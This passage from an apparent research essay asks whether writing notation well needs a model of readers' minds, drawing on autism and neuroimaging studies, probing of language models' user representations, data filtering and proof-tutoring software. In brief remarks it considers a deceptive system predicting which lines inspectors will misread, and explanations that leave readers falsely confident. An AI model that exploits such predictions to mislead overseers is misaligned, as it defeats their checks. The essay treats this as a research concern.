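So people who have a theory of mind don't always use it. A quarter of the adults failed to use it consistently in a game with four cards, after the experimenters had shown them what the speaker could and couldn't see. An engineer writing for another engineer is in a situation like the first one, where the norm of informativeness is enough. When she writes for the inspector who has misread the drawing, her situation is like the third, and she may not realise it.

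### Autism is not an absence of theory of mind

Autistic people vary in how well they model other minds, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a natural experiment in communication without any such model. The autistic children in the 2020 study averaged 3.5 out of 18 on the stories, against 10.6 for children of the same age, but their scores ranged from 0 to 14. Katsos and Andrés-Roqueta report that three of the 20 outscored the child of the same age they were paired with. Kissine warns against turning his observation about perspective-taking into a theory that autism is a deficit in theory of mind. He notes that the concept has become harder to define and that average differences between groups on the standard tests have shrunk as diagnosis has broadened.

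Researchers who study the "double empathy" problem argue that non-autistic people are often bad at understanding autistic people, so one cannot tell from a failed conversation which speaker failed to model the other. Kissine's laboratory asked autistic and non-autistic adults to rate excerpts of conversation without knowing who was autistic. Both groups rated the autistic speakers lower on qualities such as conversational flow. Low ratings went with a worse impression of the speaker only among the non-autistic raters.

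The autism research therefore supports a limited separation between using conventions and modelling minds. Some uses of language depend far less than others on tracking what another person thinks, and a person can be better at one kind of use than the other. But no group in these studies used conventions while lacking all knowledge of minds.

### Misleading signposts

Other research suggests that the two abilities have something in common. The developmental psychologists Susan Leekam and Josef Perner, with colleagues, studied a version of the false-belief test that involves no belief. A signpost shows where an ice-cream van is parked. The van then moves, but nobody turns the sign. The experimenter asks the child where the sign shows the van to be. Young children often give the van's real location, just as they often predict that the girl in the standard false-belief test will look where her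 ball really is. Children who pass one of these tests tend to pass the other. A later study found that training three-year-olds on either task improved their performance on both. In another study, autistic children had difficulty with both tasks.

Signposts work by convention. If understanding a wrong signpost takes the same ability as understanding a wrong belief, part of what psychologists call theory of mind may be a general understanding that things can misrepresent the world. A person who could check a drawing against a building and see that the drawing was wrong would then already have part of the ability needed to see that an inspector is wrong.

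Self-control could also explain the link. Both tests require the child to hold back an answer she knows to be true of the world, and children with better self-control do better at both. The studies also concern inaccurate signs. A child can follow an accurate signpost long before she can pass either test, so the overlap matters more for someone who checks notation for errors than for someone who only writes it.

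Perner and colleagues also scanned adults' brains while they reasoned about beliefs and signs. Part of the left temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear, responded to both, while the corresponding region on the right responded more specifically to beliefs. These results suggest that the two kinds of reasoning overlap only partly.

### Reading code in a scanner

Computer code is a good test of whether people think about minds when they read notation, because its rules are explicit and a machine can follow them. In 2020 Anna Ivanova, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues scanned programmers' brains as they worked out what short programs would do. Twenty-four people read Python, and 19 read ScratchJr, a graphical language for children. The participants also solved the same problems written as ordinary sentences. Code strongly engaged the "multiple demand" network, frontal and parietal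 regions that people use for many difficult tasks, including arithmetic and holding things in memory. The brain's language regions responded much less consistently. In the same year, Yun-Fei Liu, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that brain activity during Python reading overlapped most with activity during formal logic problems.

Neither network is the one brain researchers associate with thinking about other people, which includes the right temporoparietal junction and the middle of the frontal lobe. But Mazzarella and Noveck cite studies in which both irony and indirect requests engaged those regions in people without autism. This counts against Kissine's view that listeners can understand indirect requests without taking the speaker's perspective, though brain activity is only indirect evidence of what somebody is thinking.

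The results on code fit the idea that people can follow notation without thinking about its author, but they do not establish it. Neither team included a task about beliefs, so neither could compare the regions directly in the same people. Both teams also asked for the output of short, correct programs written for the research. Other work with code is closer to the story about David's cake than to the boxes of toys. A programmer who inherits 10,000 lines from a colleague who has left the company often has to work out what the colleague was trying to do, especially where the code does something odd.

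### Notations that suit human eyes and memory

Some conventions work because of facts about people that users don't need to know. The number in the definition of the metre is easier to copy correctly as 299 792 458 than as 299792458. People can take in about three or four objects at a glance without counting, and can hold only a few separate items in mind at once. Groups of three digits stay within both limits. Official guidance on SI units recommends this grouping to make long numbers easier to read, and an engineer can apply it by counting digits from the decimal point.

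Algebra has a similar custom. Mathematicians write 2 + 3x with no space between the 3 and the x, so the reader's eye groups the quantities she has to multiply first. David Landy and Robert Goldstone showed in 2007 that this kind of spacing influences even people who know the rules. Their participants judged whether equations were valid, and made more mistakes when the spacing suggested the wrong order of operations, as in 2+3 × 4. A typesetting program that omits the spaces within products protects readers from this error without containing any information about vision.

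Programmers indent the lines inside a loop or condition so that readers can see the program's structure without matching up brackets. Experiments on whether this helps have had mixed results. A 1983 study found that programmers understood code best with indents of two to four spaces, but a 2019 replication with 22 participants and eye tracking found no effect. Stefan Hanenberg and colleagues then tested nested conditions in which indentation lets readers skip the branches that don't apply, and people took more than twice as long without it. Indentation seems to help with particular tasks, and a programmer who indents everything gets the benefit without knowing which tasks those are.

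These conventions are only partly arbitrary. Writers can separate groups of digits with a space, a comma or a full stop, and the choice is as conventional as which side of the road to drive on. Grouping the digits at all is closer to what Millikan calls a skill, because its function dictates it. Even so, the size of the groups can vary. Indian writers put 12,34,567 where others put 1,234,567. Some philosophers, including Cailin O'Connor, accordingly treat conventionality as a matter of degree.

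A writer can use such a notation without knowing what its designers knew about readers, but only if her readers resemble theirs. Indentation shows a sighted programmer where a loop ends, but a blind programmer may use software that reads code aloud and either leaves out the spaces or announces how many there are. Someone who indents purely from habit has no reason to add a comment marking the end of the loop for a blind reader.

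## Whether a language model can know formats without knowing people

A language model might come closer than any person to knowing a notation without knowing about minds, because its developers choose the text it learns from. But they usually choose an enormous sample of human writing, most of it meant for other people to read.

### Why models learn the two together

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After stating the beam formula, a textbook often derives the 48, but a calculation sheet almost never does. Suppose the derivation follows in 80% of textbooks and 2% of sheets, and the two are equally common. A model that can't tell them apart can at best give a derivation a probability of 41%, which leaves an average uncertainty of 0.98 bits. Telling them apart reduces this to 0.43 bits. Training rewards every such reduction,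 so it rewards picking up clues about who wrote a text and for whom.

Predicting a calculation sheet takes only genre norms and a rough idea of the reader, but stories give a model reason to track individuals. "She looked for her keys in the" is likely to end differently if someone moved the keys while she was out. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, point out that text gives only indirect evidence of mental states, whereas a model can learn grammar fairly easily from local patterns. They suggest that a model under pressure to compress what it learns might use the same machinery to reason about minds and to interpret language in context. That is a reason to expect models to learn the two together, but it doesn't show that they have to, since a table of unit prefixes, for example, contains nothing about anybody's beliefs.

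### What models represent about their users

The best-known early evidence that chatbots build models of their users came from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user was given a role, such as someone with a college education or someone with only some schooling. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the user's level of education from the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes were 96% accurate on conversations not used in training.

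Chen and colleagues also altered that activity to see whether the answers changed. They asked the model 30 questions whose answers might depend on education, pushing it towards "college" the first time and "some schooling" the second. Another model, GPT-4, correctly identified which answer was which for all 30. Altering other attributes sometimes changed the content of an answer as well as its style. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available.

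*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reports that a classifier that saw only short sequences from the text of the conversations, and none of the model's internal activity, scored between 92% and 98% on the four attributes. This was about as well as the probes did, because the conversations had been written to reveal the attribute in their wording. Garg concludes that the probes' scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. The altered answers are better evidence that something inside the model affects what it writes, although the researchers may have been adjusting a writing style rather than a representation of a person.

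Later work is more directly relevant to explanations. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) averaged a model's activity over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They took the difference to be a direction that represents expertise, and tested it with 2,000 questions about 20 occupations. Pushing the model's activity in that direction raised the reading level of its answers, and pushing the other way lowered it. The activity also lay further in the expert direction when the user claimed a relevant profession than when she claimed an unrelated one.

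Reading level here comes from formulas that count long sentences, long words and unfamiliar words, so a higher score doesn't mean that an expert could use the answer better. The same direction also affected whether the models decided to hire people based on their résumés. For the smallest model, pushing towards expertise raised the hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing away from it lowered the rate to 25%. Whatever helps the model choose its words for a reader therefore also affects how it judges people.

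Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, avoided planted cues by training on about 58,000 existing conversations and prompts. Their method uses two copies of the same model:

1. One copy gets a conversation and multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as education and trust in AI. The researchers record the probability it gives each answer.
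2. A small added component compresses that copy's internal activity after the conversation into 128 numbers.
3. The other copy gets the questions but not the conversation. A second added component writes the 128 numbers into its activity.
4. Training adjusts only the two added components, until the copy that never saw the conversation gives the same answers as the one that did.

The 128 numbers then work as a record of the user that researchers can read and edit. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing them changed 78% of the model's answers about the chosen attribute. Editing the model's full internal activity in the ordinary way changed 21%, and a random edit of the same size changed 13%. The advantage over ordinary editing was smaller in two other models, at 23 and 13 percentage points. Edits also affected what the models wrote, such as a film recommendation. Editing the user's apparent intent changed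 whether a model refused an identically worded harmful request.

Holmov and colleagues also found support for Garg's doubts. Probes trained on prompts with planted cues scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Their own edits were not very selective either, since changing one attribute in Llama also changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve. A developer who wanted a system to represent a reader's education but not, say, her trust in AI might find the two hard to separate.

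All of these attributes describe classes of readers, not individuals. Knowing that a reader has a degree is different from knowing that she thinks the walls grip the ends of the beam. The experiments show that models use rough pictures of their users when they write, but don't test whether a model can represent one reader's particular mistake.

### Separate parts inside a model

If a language model used different neurons for code and mathematics than for reasoning about people, a developer might hope to keep one set without the other. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a division in six models, using 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

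Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. In one social pair, somebody takes credit in one version and helps with a flat tyre in the other, which changes the likely emotion from anger to gratitude. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the answers and selected the top 0.1% for each task. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks of the same kind and 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. They then gave the neurons in each set the activity they would have had on the other problem in the pair, and measured the effect on all the other tasks.

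| Neurons disturbed | Fall in accuracy on tasks of the same kind | Fall on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is the best evidence that the two kinds of knowledge can be separate inside a model, and it fits the brain scans of people reading code. GPT-2, an old model that could not do the reasoning tasks, did not show this division between the three kinds of reasoning, so vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain the pattern.

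But disturbing the social neurons hurt performance on social tasks less than disturbing each other group hurt performance on its own kind of task. Average accuracy on each kind of task started between 81% and 85%, so the models could still answer most of the social questions. Using paired problems also limits the result. Both versions of a problem need the same grammar and the same memory for who did what, so the method tends to miss neurons that do this shared work because they contribute little to the difference between the answers.

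*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) describes a way to find the small set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that most affect a model's theory-of-mind scores. Disturbing these parameters lowered those scores, but it also made the model worse at locating information in a text and understanding language. In models that use a common scheme for encoding the position of each word, the changes did this damage by disrupting that scheme. A model that loses track of word order can't work out who left the room before the ball moved, so it will fail a false-belief test regardless of what it represents about minds.

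Understanding language in context seems harder to separate from understanding minds than arithmetic is. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested 48 models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. The two scores correlated at 0.68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language ability did. The researchers call their evidence for shared mechanisms suggestive. Some correlation was likely from the start, because better models tend to do better at most things and the classification the researchers used counts understanding non-literal communication as part of theory of mind.

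Together, these studies suggest that a model could lose much of its social reasoning and still handle units, algebra and code. They provide less evidence about genre norms. None of the tasks required a model to decide whether to leave out the derivation of the 48, and it isn't clear whether that decision would depend more on the neurons for formal reasoning or on those for reasoning about people.

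### What theory-of-mind tests measure

A developer who wanted to certify that a system knows nothing about minds would probably start with the tests psychologists use on children. Hu, Sosa and Ullman explain why the results are hard to interpret in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). Researchers who say that a model "has" theory of mind may mean that it gives the same answers as people, or that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. For example, a program that looks up products in a table gives the same answers as someone who can multiply, but it hasn't learned to multiply.

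A model can pass a false-belief test without reasoning about beliefs. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually there. Failures can also be hard to interpret. In a well-known variation, a transparent bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Several models predicted that a person looking at the bag would expect chocolate. They may have failed to reason about beliefs, or they may have failed to connect transparency with seeing. People also do worse on such variations, though not as badly as the models did.

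Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, showed how easily training can raise the scores. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers in the right format, to train small models on 3,200 questions about where people think an object is. These questions had up to three layers of belief, and the test questions had four. In a typical test question, the model had to say where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is. A model with half a billion parameters went from 24% to 86% on the test, while GPT-4o, a far larger model without this training, got 46%.

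Models with up to 3 billion parameters mostly stopped writing out their reasoning as they improved. One model's responses became 88% shorter while its accuracy on a related test doubled. Models with 7 billion parameters kept writing down what each character believed, and one model's reasoning helped another model answer correctly even after the researchers removed the conclusion. But training on the correct answers alone worked about as well as reinforcement learning. A script generated most of the training stories from templates, so the models may have learned rules that work for those templates. The short responses don't prove that they did, since a model can do a calculation internally without writing it down.

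The safety argument depends less on whether a model reasons as people do than on whether it correctly predicts what real readers will do. A crude rule that inspectors skip the line about supports would help a deceptive system as much as a detailed theory of their minds. A system's score on stories about tangerines, high or low, doesn't show whether it has such a rule.

### Filtering the training text

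Removing an ability from a trained model is difficult because a little further training often brings it back. Some researchers therefore try to keep the model from acquiring the ability in the first place. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to produce a model that knew little medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but still knew biology. They filtered individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents.

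Rathi and Radford first labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which researchers can describe in words. Language models wrote the descriptions and used them to pick out about 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. The label was then extended to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Labelling all the training text this way would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used the labels to train a small classifier. It uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program.

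They then trained new models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the input, but the models were not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced the tokens. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice medical exams. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects did not change noticeably.

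In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered whole documents about dangerous biology from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They found no loss of unrelated abilities, and the models resisted relearning the missing subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on it. But the models could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. That could be an advantage for an explainer, since its user could include a list of readers' common mistakes in the prompt.

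Neither filter targeted knowledge of minds, which would be much harder to isolate. Medicine has its own vocabulary, but mental states come up in every kind of writing. Even a proof may use phrases like "we want to show" and "recall that". Keeping these phrases would leave in some evidence about readers, but removing them would also remove examples of how mathematicians write, so the model's grasp of genre norms might suffer as biology did in the medical experiment, and probably more. A filter could also miss a story in which someone looks in the wrong drawer, if the story never uses the word "thinks". Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for medical knowledge and might miss other text that builds the same ability. They also note that GPT-2 picked up some French from short phrases in English documents, which suggests the leakage that worried Kumar and Garrabrant would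 be hard to prevent.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) give a reason to doubt that filtering is worthwhile. They compared a random sample of web text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. Small models did better on filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

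This does not contradict the medical results. Mohri and colleagues tested filters for quality, such as one that removes repetitive pages, and measured general performance. A developer who wants a model to be ignorant of something may accept a loss in general performance. But if a large model can learn from scrambled documents, it might also learn about people from the fragments a filter leaves behind. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend for medicine, where filtering became more effective as models grew, but their largest model was tiny by current standards. They acknowledge that the trend might reverse in larger models.

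### A controlled comparison

None of these studies compares the explanations of two models that differ only in what they learned about minds. Researchers could adapt O'Brien and colleagues' method to do so by training several models with the same design on the same number of tokens, changing only the text.

| Training text | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Everything | How well an ordinary model of this size explains |
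| No stories, advice or discussion about mental states | What a model can learn from conventions when technical writing still addresses its readers |
| The same, with phrases such as "recall that" also removed | How much genre norms depend on those phrases |
| An equal amount of text removed on some other subject | Whether any loss comes simply from having less text |
| Only code, mathematics and computer-generated exercises | What happens when very little ordinary writing remains |

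Even the last model would still learn something about people, because programmers write comments for one another, and any exercises written by a language model would carry over some habits from human text. The models would also need some training in how to answer requests. Ratings from human reviewers would reintroduce information about readers, so every model should learn from the same set of worked documents instead.

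Tests of notation would cover unit conversions, significant figures, the layout of a calculation sheet, and mistakes such as reading pound-force seconds as newton-seconds. To test genre norms, researchers could give each model a full derivation and compare the steps it leaves out with those published authors leave out. Tests of theory of mind should use newly written stories and include outdated signposts as well as mistaken people, to separate trouble with beliefs from trouble with outdated information in general. Researchers could also ask each model which line of a sheet inspectors will misread, and compare its answer with what real inspectors do. Researchers who use probes should report how well the text alone predicts the same thing, as Garg recommends.

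The most important part of the study would test the write-ups on readers. The researchers would give each model the same correct result for the beam and have it write up the result for inspectors, second-year students and homeowners. They would assign readers to the write-ups at random and plant an error in half of the write-ups, such as a load of 1.1 kilonewtons in place of 11. They would record whether readers found the error and whether they could say if the beam would still pass with twice the load. It would not, because it would sag 17 mm and the limit is 11 mm. Some readers would first see a misleading sketch showing the walls gripping the ends of the beam, and half of the readers would be able to ask the model questions. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of readers who find the error would take about 290 people in each group.

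If readers did equally well with the filtered models, even after the misleading sketch, that would favour the view that knowing conventions is enough. If they did worse only when they couldn't ask questions, that would strengthen the case for a rough picture corrected by questions. A gap that remained even with questions, but only among readers who had seen the sketch, would suggest that an explainer needs to model individuals. If the filtered models did badly on units and layout, training would have failed to separate the two kinds of knowledge.

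The researchers should also ask readers how confident they are. If readers of the unfiltered model's write-ups felt surer of the result but missed more of the planted errors, Kumar and Garrabrant's worry would apply to ordinary explanations, even from a system nobody had trained to deceive.

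## Choosing the size of steps in a mathematical proof

Anyone who writes out a proof must decide how many inferences to combine in each line, the same choice the engineer faced over the derivation of the 48. A reader may get lost if a line combines too many or lose patience if it combines too few. Ganesalingam and Gowers adjusted their prover's rules until its proofs looked right to them. A group at Saarland University in Germany, which was building software to teach students to write proofs, tried to calculate the right step size. Because the calculation is explicit, one can check which of its inputs describe the proof and which describe the reader.

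### One mathematical fact per step

A program that measures the size of a proof step needs a unit, and the steps of formal logic are too small to serve as one. Suppose a proof has established that U is a subset of V and that a belongs to U. A mathematician writes that a therefore belongs to V, by the definition of subset. *Proof step analysis for proof tutoring* (Schiller, Dietrich and Benzmüller, 2008) shows that natural deduction, a standard system of formal logic, needs six steps for this. Starting from a definition that covers all sets, one substitutes U, substitutes V, keeps one direction of the "if and only if", concludes that everything in U is in V, substitutes a, and concludes that a is in V.

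The same argument takes one step at the "assertion level", a term introduced by the computer scientist Xiaorong Huang. Each step at this level applies a single definition, axiom, theorem or lemma to facts already in the proof. The Saarland group's proof assistant, Ωmega, searches directly for proofs with steps of this size.

The group had first tried counting natural-deduction steps, a smaller unit. *Judging Granularity for Automated Mathematics Teaching*, by Schiller, Benzmüller and Van de Veire, reports the counts for twenty proof steps that students had written and tutors had rated for size. Steps of the right size needed 5.0 natural-deduction steps on average, and steps that were too big needed 10.3. But the standard deviations were 5.1 and 7.7, so the count could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of step. Limiting a theorem prover's time works no better. EPGY, another teaching program,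 gave a prover a few seconds to verify each student's step, and the prover accepted some large leaps and failed on some trivial steps.

### A fixed standard

The simplest policy is to write every proof to the same standard, whoever reads it. *Granularity-Adaptive Proof Presentation* (Schiller and Benzmüller, 2009) describes one such standard, "what-you-need-is-what-you-stated", which Serge Autexier and Armin Fiedler proposed. The writer spells out every assertion-level step, and each step uses only facts readily available from earlier steps or from the assertions themselves. A program can check a proof against this standard without information about the reader.

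Autexier and Fiedler applied it to a proof from an introductory textbook on real analysis. The theorem is that A ∩ (B ∪ C) = (A ∩ B) ∪ (A ∩ C), which means that whatever is in A and also in B or C is in both A and B or in both A and C, and vice versa. They concluded that even this simple proof falls short because it leaves out some details. For example, one line has y in A ∩ B or in A ∩ C, and the next has y in A, and in B or C. To get from the first line to the second, a reader has to apply the definition of ∩ twice and then use a law of logic about "and" and "or".

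Ωmega's full proof of the theorem has fifteen steps. The textbook's version, which Schiller and Benzmüller rearranged into a more natural order, has twelve. It combines inferences in only two places, both times using the definition of ∩ twice in one line. Few students who have got that far would need to see the two uses separately, so the standard probably requires more detail than the book's readers need, though a beginner might still find it helpful.

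### Learning from tutors

Schiller and Benzmüller wanted a program that could learn when to combine steps. The group's first evidence came from 37 students who typed proofs about relations into a mock tutoring program, while four experienced tutors supplied its replies. The tutors rated each step as too detailed, appropriate or too coarse. In a typical session, they objected to the size of about two of the roughly 25 contributions.

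Schiller and colleagues noticed in these ratings that tutors never objected when a student used the same definition twice in one step, but sometimes did when a step combined different definitions. The researchers suggest this is because a person has to recall a repeated definition only once. Naming the reason for a step also helped. One tutor rated a student's last step too coarse and asked for a justification, then accepted the proof when the student named the definition.

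These observations became features, numbers that describe a step. There are about twenty general features, plus one for each concept and each branch of mathematics. A tutor labels a sample of steps as too small, appropriate or too big, and standard machine-learning software looks for if-then rules that predict the labels from the features. In *Adaptive Assertion-Level Proofs*, Benzmüller and Schiller sort the features into four groups.

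| Group | What the program records | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Whether the step introduces an assumption or a subgoal, resembles earlier steps, or changes only one part of a formula | The proof |
| Amount and variety | How many inferences and different concepts the step combines, and which branches of mathematics they come from | The proof |
| Explicitness | Whether the text names the concepts it uses | The wording |
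| User knowledge | How many of the concepts the user has mastered, and how many she has not | The reader |

Only the last group concerns the reader, and it relies on a short record of what the student has mastered. *Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs* (Autexier, Dietrich and Schiller, 2012) says the record has one entry for each definition or lemma, marked as mastered or not. The program can change an entry to "mastered" once the student has used the concept correctly a number of times. When the program presents a proof instead of checking one, it updates the record as the proof proceeds. For a written document, then, a list of what a course has covered could provide the starting entries, and the text so far could provide the rest.

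### The inverse of a composed relation

Schiller and Benzmüller illustrate the method in *Proof Granularity as an Empirical Problem?* with a theorem about relations. A relation is a set of ordered pairs. Let R link each pupil to her teachers, and let S link each teacher to the school that employs him. The composed relation R ∘ S then links a pupil to any school that employs one of her teachers. The inverse of a relation, written with ⁻¹, reverses every pair, so R⁻¹ means "teaches" and S⁻¹ means "employs". The theorem is that (R ∘ S)⁻¹ = S⁻¹ ∘ R⁻¹. In this example, to get back from the school to the pupil, you follow "employs" and then "teaches".

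Half of the proof shows that every pair in the left-hand relation is also in the right-hand one. It begins with three lines:

1. Assume that (y, x) is in (R ∘ S)⁻¹. The goal is to show that (y, x) is in S⁻¹ ∘ R⁻¹.
2. Then (x, y) is in R ∘ S.
3. So there is a z such that (x, z) is in R and (z, y) is in S.

In the example, pupil x has a teacher z, and school y employs z. A mathematician with tutoring experience rated three possible versions of the fourth line.

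| Possible fourth line | Inferences it combines | Tutor's verdict | Verdict of the five rules below |
|---|---|---|---|
| (z, x) is in R⁻¹ and (z, y) is in S | One: the definition of inverse | Too small | Appropriate |
| (z, x) is in R⁻¹ and (y, z) is in S⁻¹ | Two: the definition of inverse, twice | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| This part of the proof is finished | Three: inverse twice, then composition | Too big | Depends on the reader |

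Schiller and Benzmüller also print a sample set of five rules that the software had learned. The program uses the first one that applies:

1. If the step combines at most two inferences, it is appropriate.
2. If the reader has not mastered two to four of its concepts, and its "relations" count is two to four, it is too big.
3. If it combines three or four inferences, and its "relations" count is zero or one, it is too big.
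4. If the reader has not mastered at most one of its concepts, it is appropriate.
5. Otherwise, it is appropriate.

The "relations" count measures how much of the step belongs to the theory of relations. We assume that it counts inferences, so it is three for the longest version of the line. Counting concepts instead would give two and lead to the same verdicts.

Rule 1 classifies both of the shorter versions as appropriate. The tutor agreed about the version that uses the definition of inverse twice, but found the one that uses it once too small. None of the five rules gives the verdict "too small", so the set could not have matched the tutor on this version.

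Rule 1 does not apply to the longest version, which combines three inferences. If the reader has mastered neither inverses nor composition, the step is too big under rule 2, as the tutor said. If she has mastered at least one of them, neither rule 2 nor rule 3 applies, and the step is appropriate under rule 4. The line and the proof are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the reader's knowledge. A teacher could test that knowledge with a two-question quiz.

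These rules are only an illustration, and they have obvious flaws. Rule 4 is redundant because rule 5 gives the same answer. Under these rules, a step that combined ten inferences would count as appropriate for anyone who had mastered all but one of its concepts, probably because the sample contained few steps that long.

### How much the reader's record adds

Schiller and Benzmüller derived a better set of rules from one mathematician's judgments of 135 steps, each of which combined one to three inferences. In tests on steps left out of the training, rules of this kind matched his verdict 86.7% of the time. Under one of these rules, a line is too small if it uses a definition once where it could have used it twice and the reader has mastered everything in the line. This rule matches the tutor's verdict on the shortest version of the fourth line if the reader has mastered inverses. The set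 also matches the tutor's verdicts on the other two versions, whatever the reader knows. This isn't an independent test, because the three versions come from the same series of experiments and may have been among the 135 steps.

The published rules include the number of steps each one decided. Rules that don't use the student's record decided 107 of the 135 steps, so changing the record could have altered the verdict on at most 28. An earlier sample of 47 steps from the students' dialogues also suggests that the record adds little. In that sample, the software found two very simple rules that made about the same number of errors. One classified a step as too big if it used more than one concept that was new to the student, and the other did so if the step combined more than three inferences. Long steps tend to use more unfamiliar concepts, so the length of a step would already have given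 a program much of the information in the student's record.

The same verdicts can guide a program that writes proofs. Schiller and Benzmüller's program goes through Ωmega's full proof and adds inferences to the current line as long as the line is classified as too small. It prints the line once it is classified as appropriate, and if one more inference would make it too big, it prints the line without that inference. It also checks whether the line needs to name the definitions it uses. The program reproduced all twelve steps of the textbook proof, including the jump that violated Autexier and Fiedler's standard. But the rules used here were designed to match that proof, so the result shows that the features can describe the textbook's choice of steps, not that students find such steps easy to follow.

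No feature records what the reader is attending to or how she feels, and the researchers chose to leave such information out of the later experiments. In one of the earlier dialogues, a student wrote a chain of equations that contained a mistake and added, "Can I do it like that?" The tutor replied that this was a little too fast. Schiller and Benzmüller thought that the student's uncertainty might have affected the tutor's judgement. In the next round, a program therefore generated the steps, and the tutor was told only what the simulated student knew and was supposed to learn. This made the effect of the proof itself easier to measure, but it meant that the tutor had no student's doubts to respond to. The good match with the tutor's verdicts therefore doesn't show that tutors ignore a real student's worries.

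Tutors, unlike most explainers, ask for detail partly to find out what a student understands. One student went directly from (x, y) being in (R ∘ S)⁻¹ to its being in S⁻¹ ∘ R⁻¹, a leap of five inferences, and the tutor asked for intermediate steps. Schiller and colleagues point out that the leap isn't obvious, because the order of composition matters. A student who wrongly thought that order made no difference could have written the same correct line. A writer who already has a correct proof needs to include only what helps the reader, so rules learned from tutors may produce proofs with more detail than readers want. The researchers compared their rules with tutors' opinions and did not measure how well anyone understood the resulting proofs.

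### Four experts, four standards

The group expected experts to differ and collected judgements from four of them. Autexier and colleagues report that the four approved of steps containing a single assertion-level inference 93%, 69%, 83% and 96% of the time. If they treated Ωmega's fifteen-step proof in the same way, the strictest would object to about five of its lines and the most lenient to fewer than one. The researchers found only moderate agreement after allowing for the fact that most steps were labelled "appropriate", which makes agreement look better than it is. Their software also learned to imitate some of the experts better than others. *Granularity Analysis for Mathematical Proofs* (2013), a journal article on the four experts, concludes that assertion-level steps are a suitable basis for judging size, but that the judgements involve "a degree of subjectivity".

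Each expert received a description of what the simulated student knew, so different information about the reader probably doesn't explain their disagreement. They may have imagined different students who fitted that description, or had different ideas of good mathematical writing. Customs also vary between courses. According to *A Collaboratively-Derived Research Agenda for E-assessment in Undergraduate Mathematics*, a logic course might require students to cite particular axioms and rules of deduction that a calculus course would let them leave out.

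This variation is a problem for the view that knowing the conventions is enough, because there is no single convention about step size, and somebody has to tell the program which course or expert to follow. But it gives little support to the view that an explainer must model the individual, since experts given the same description of a student still disagreed about what suited her. When the researchers considered only judgements on which three of the four experts agreed, the most useful feature was the number of assertion-level inferences in the step, so their agreement was mostly about the proof.

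### P.rex and the reader's memory

Several years before he and Autexier proposed their fixed standard, Fiedler had designed a program that adapts to each reader in much more detail. *Macroplanning with a Cognitive Architecture for the Adaptive Explanation of Proofs* (Fiedler, 1998) describes P.rex, short for "proof explainer". It is based on ACT-R, a psychological theory of how people store and retrieve knowledge. P.rex keeps a list of facts that the user presumably knows and gives each fact i an activation:

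Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼᵢ

Bᵢ is the base level of fact i, which falls while the fact goes unused. The sum adds a boost from related facts, where Sⱼᵢ is the strength of the association between fact j and fact i, and Wⱼ is the current weight of fact j. If the activation drops below a threshold, P.rex treats the fact as forgotten. By the tenth page of a proof, the user may therefore have forgotten a lemma from the first, which a simple list of mastered concepts would not show.

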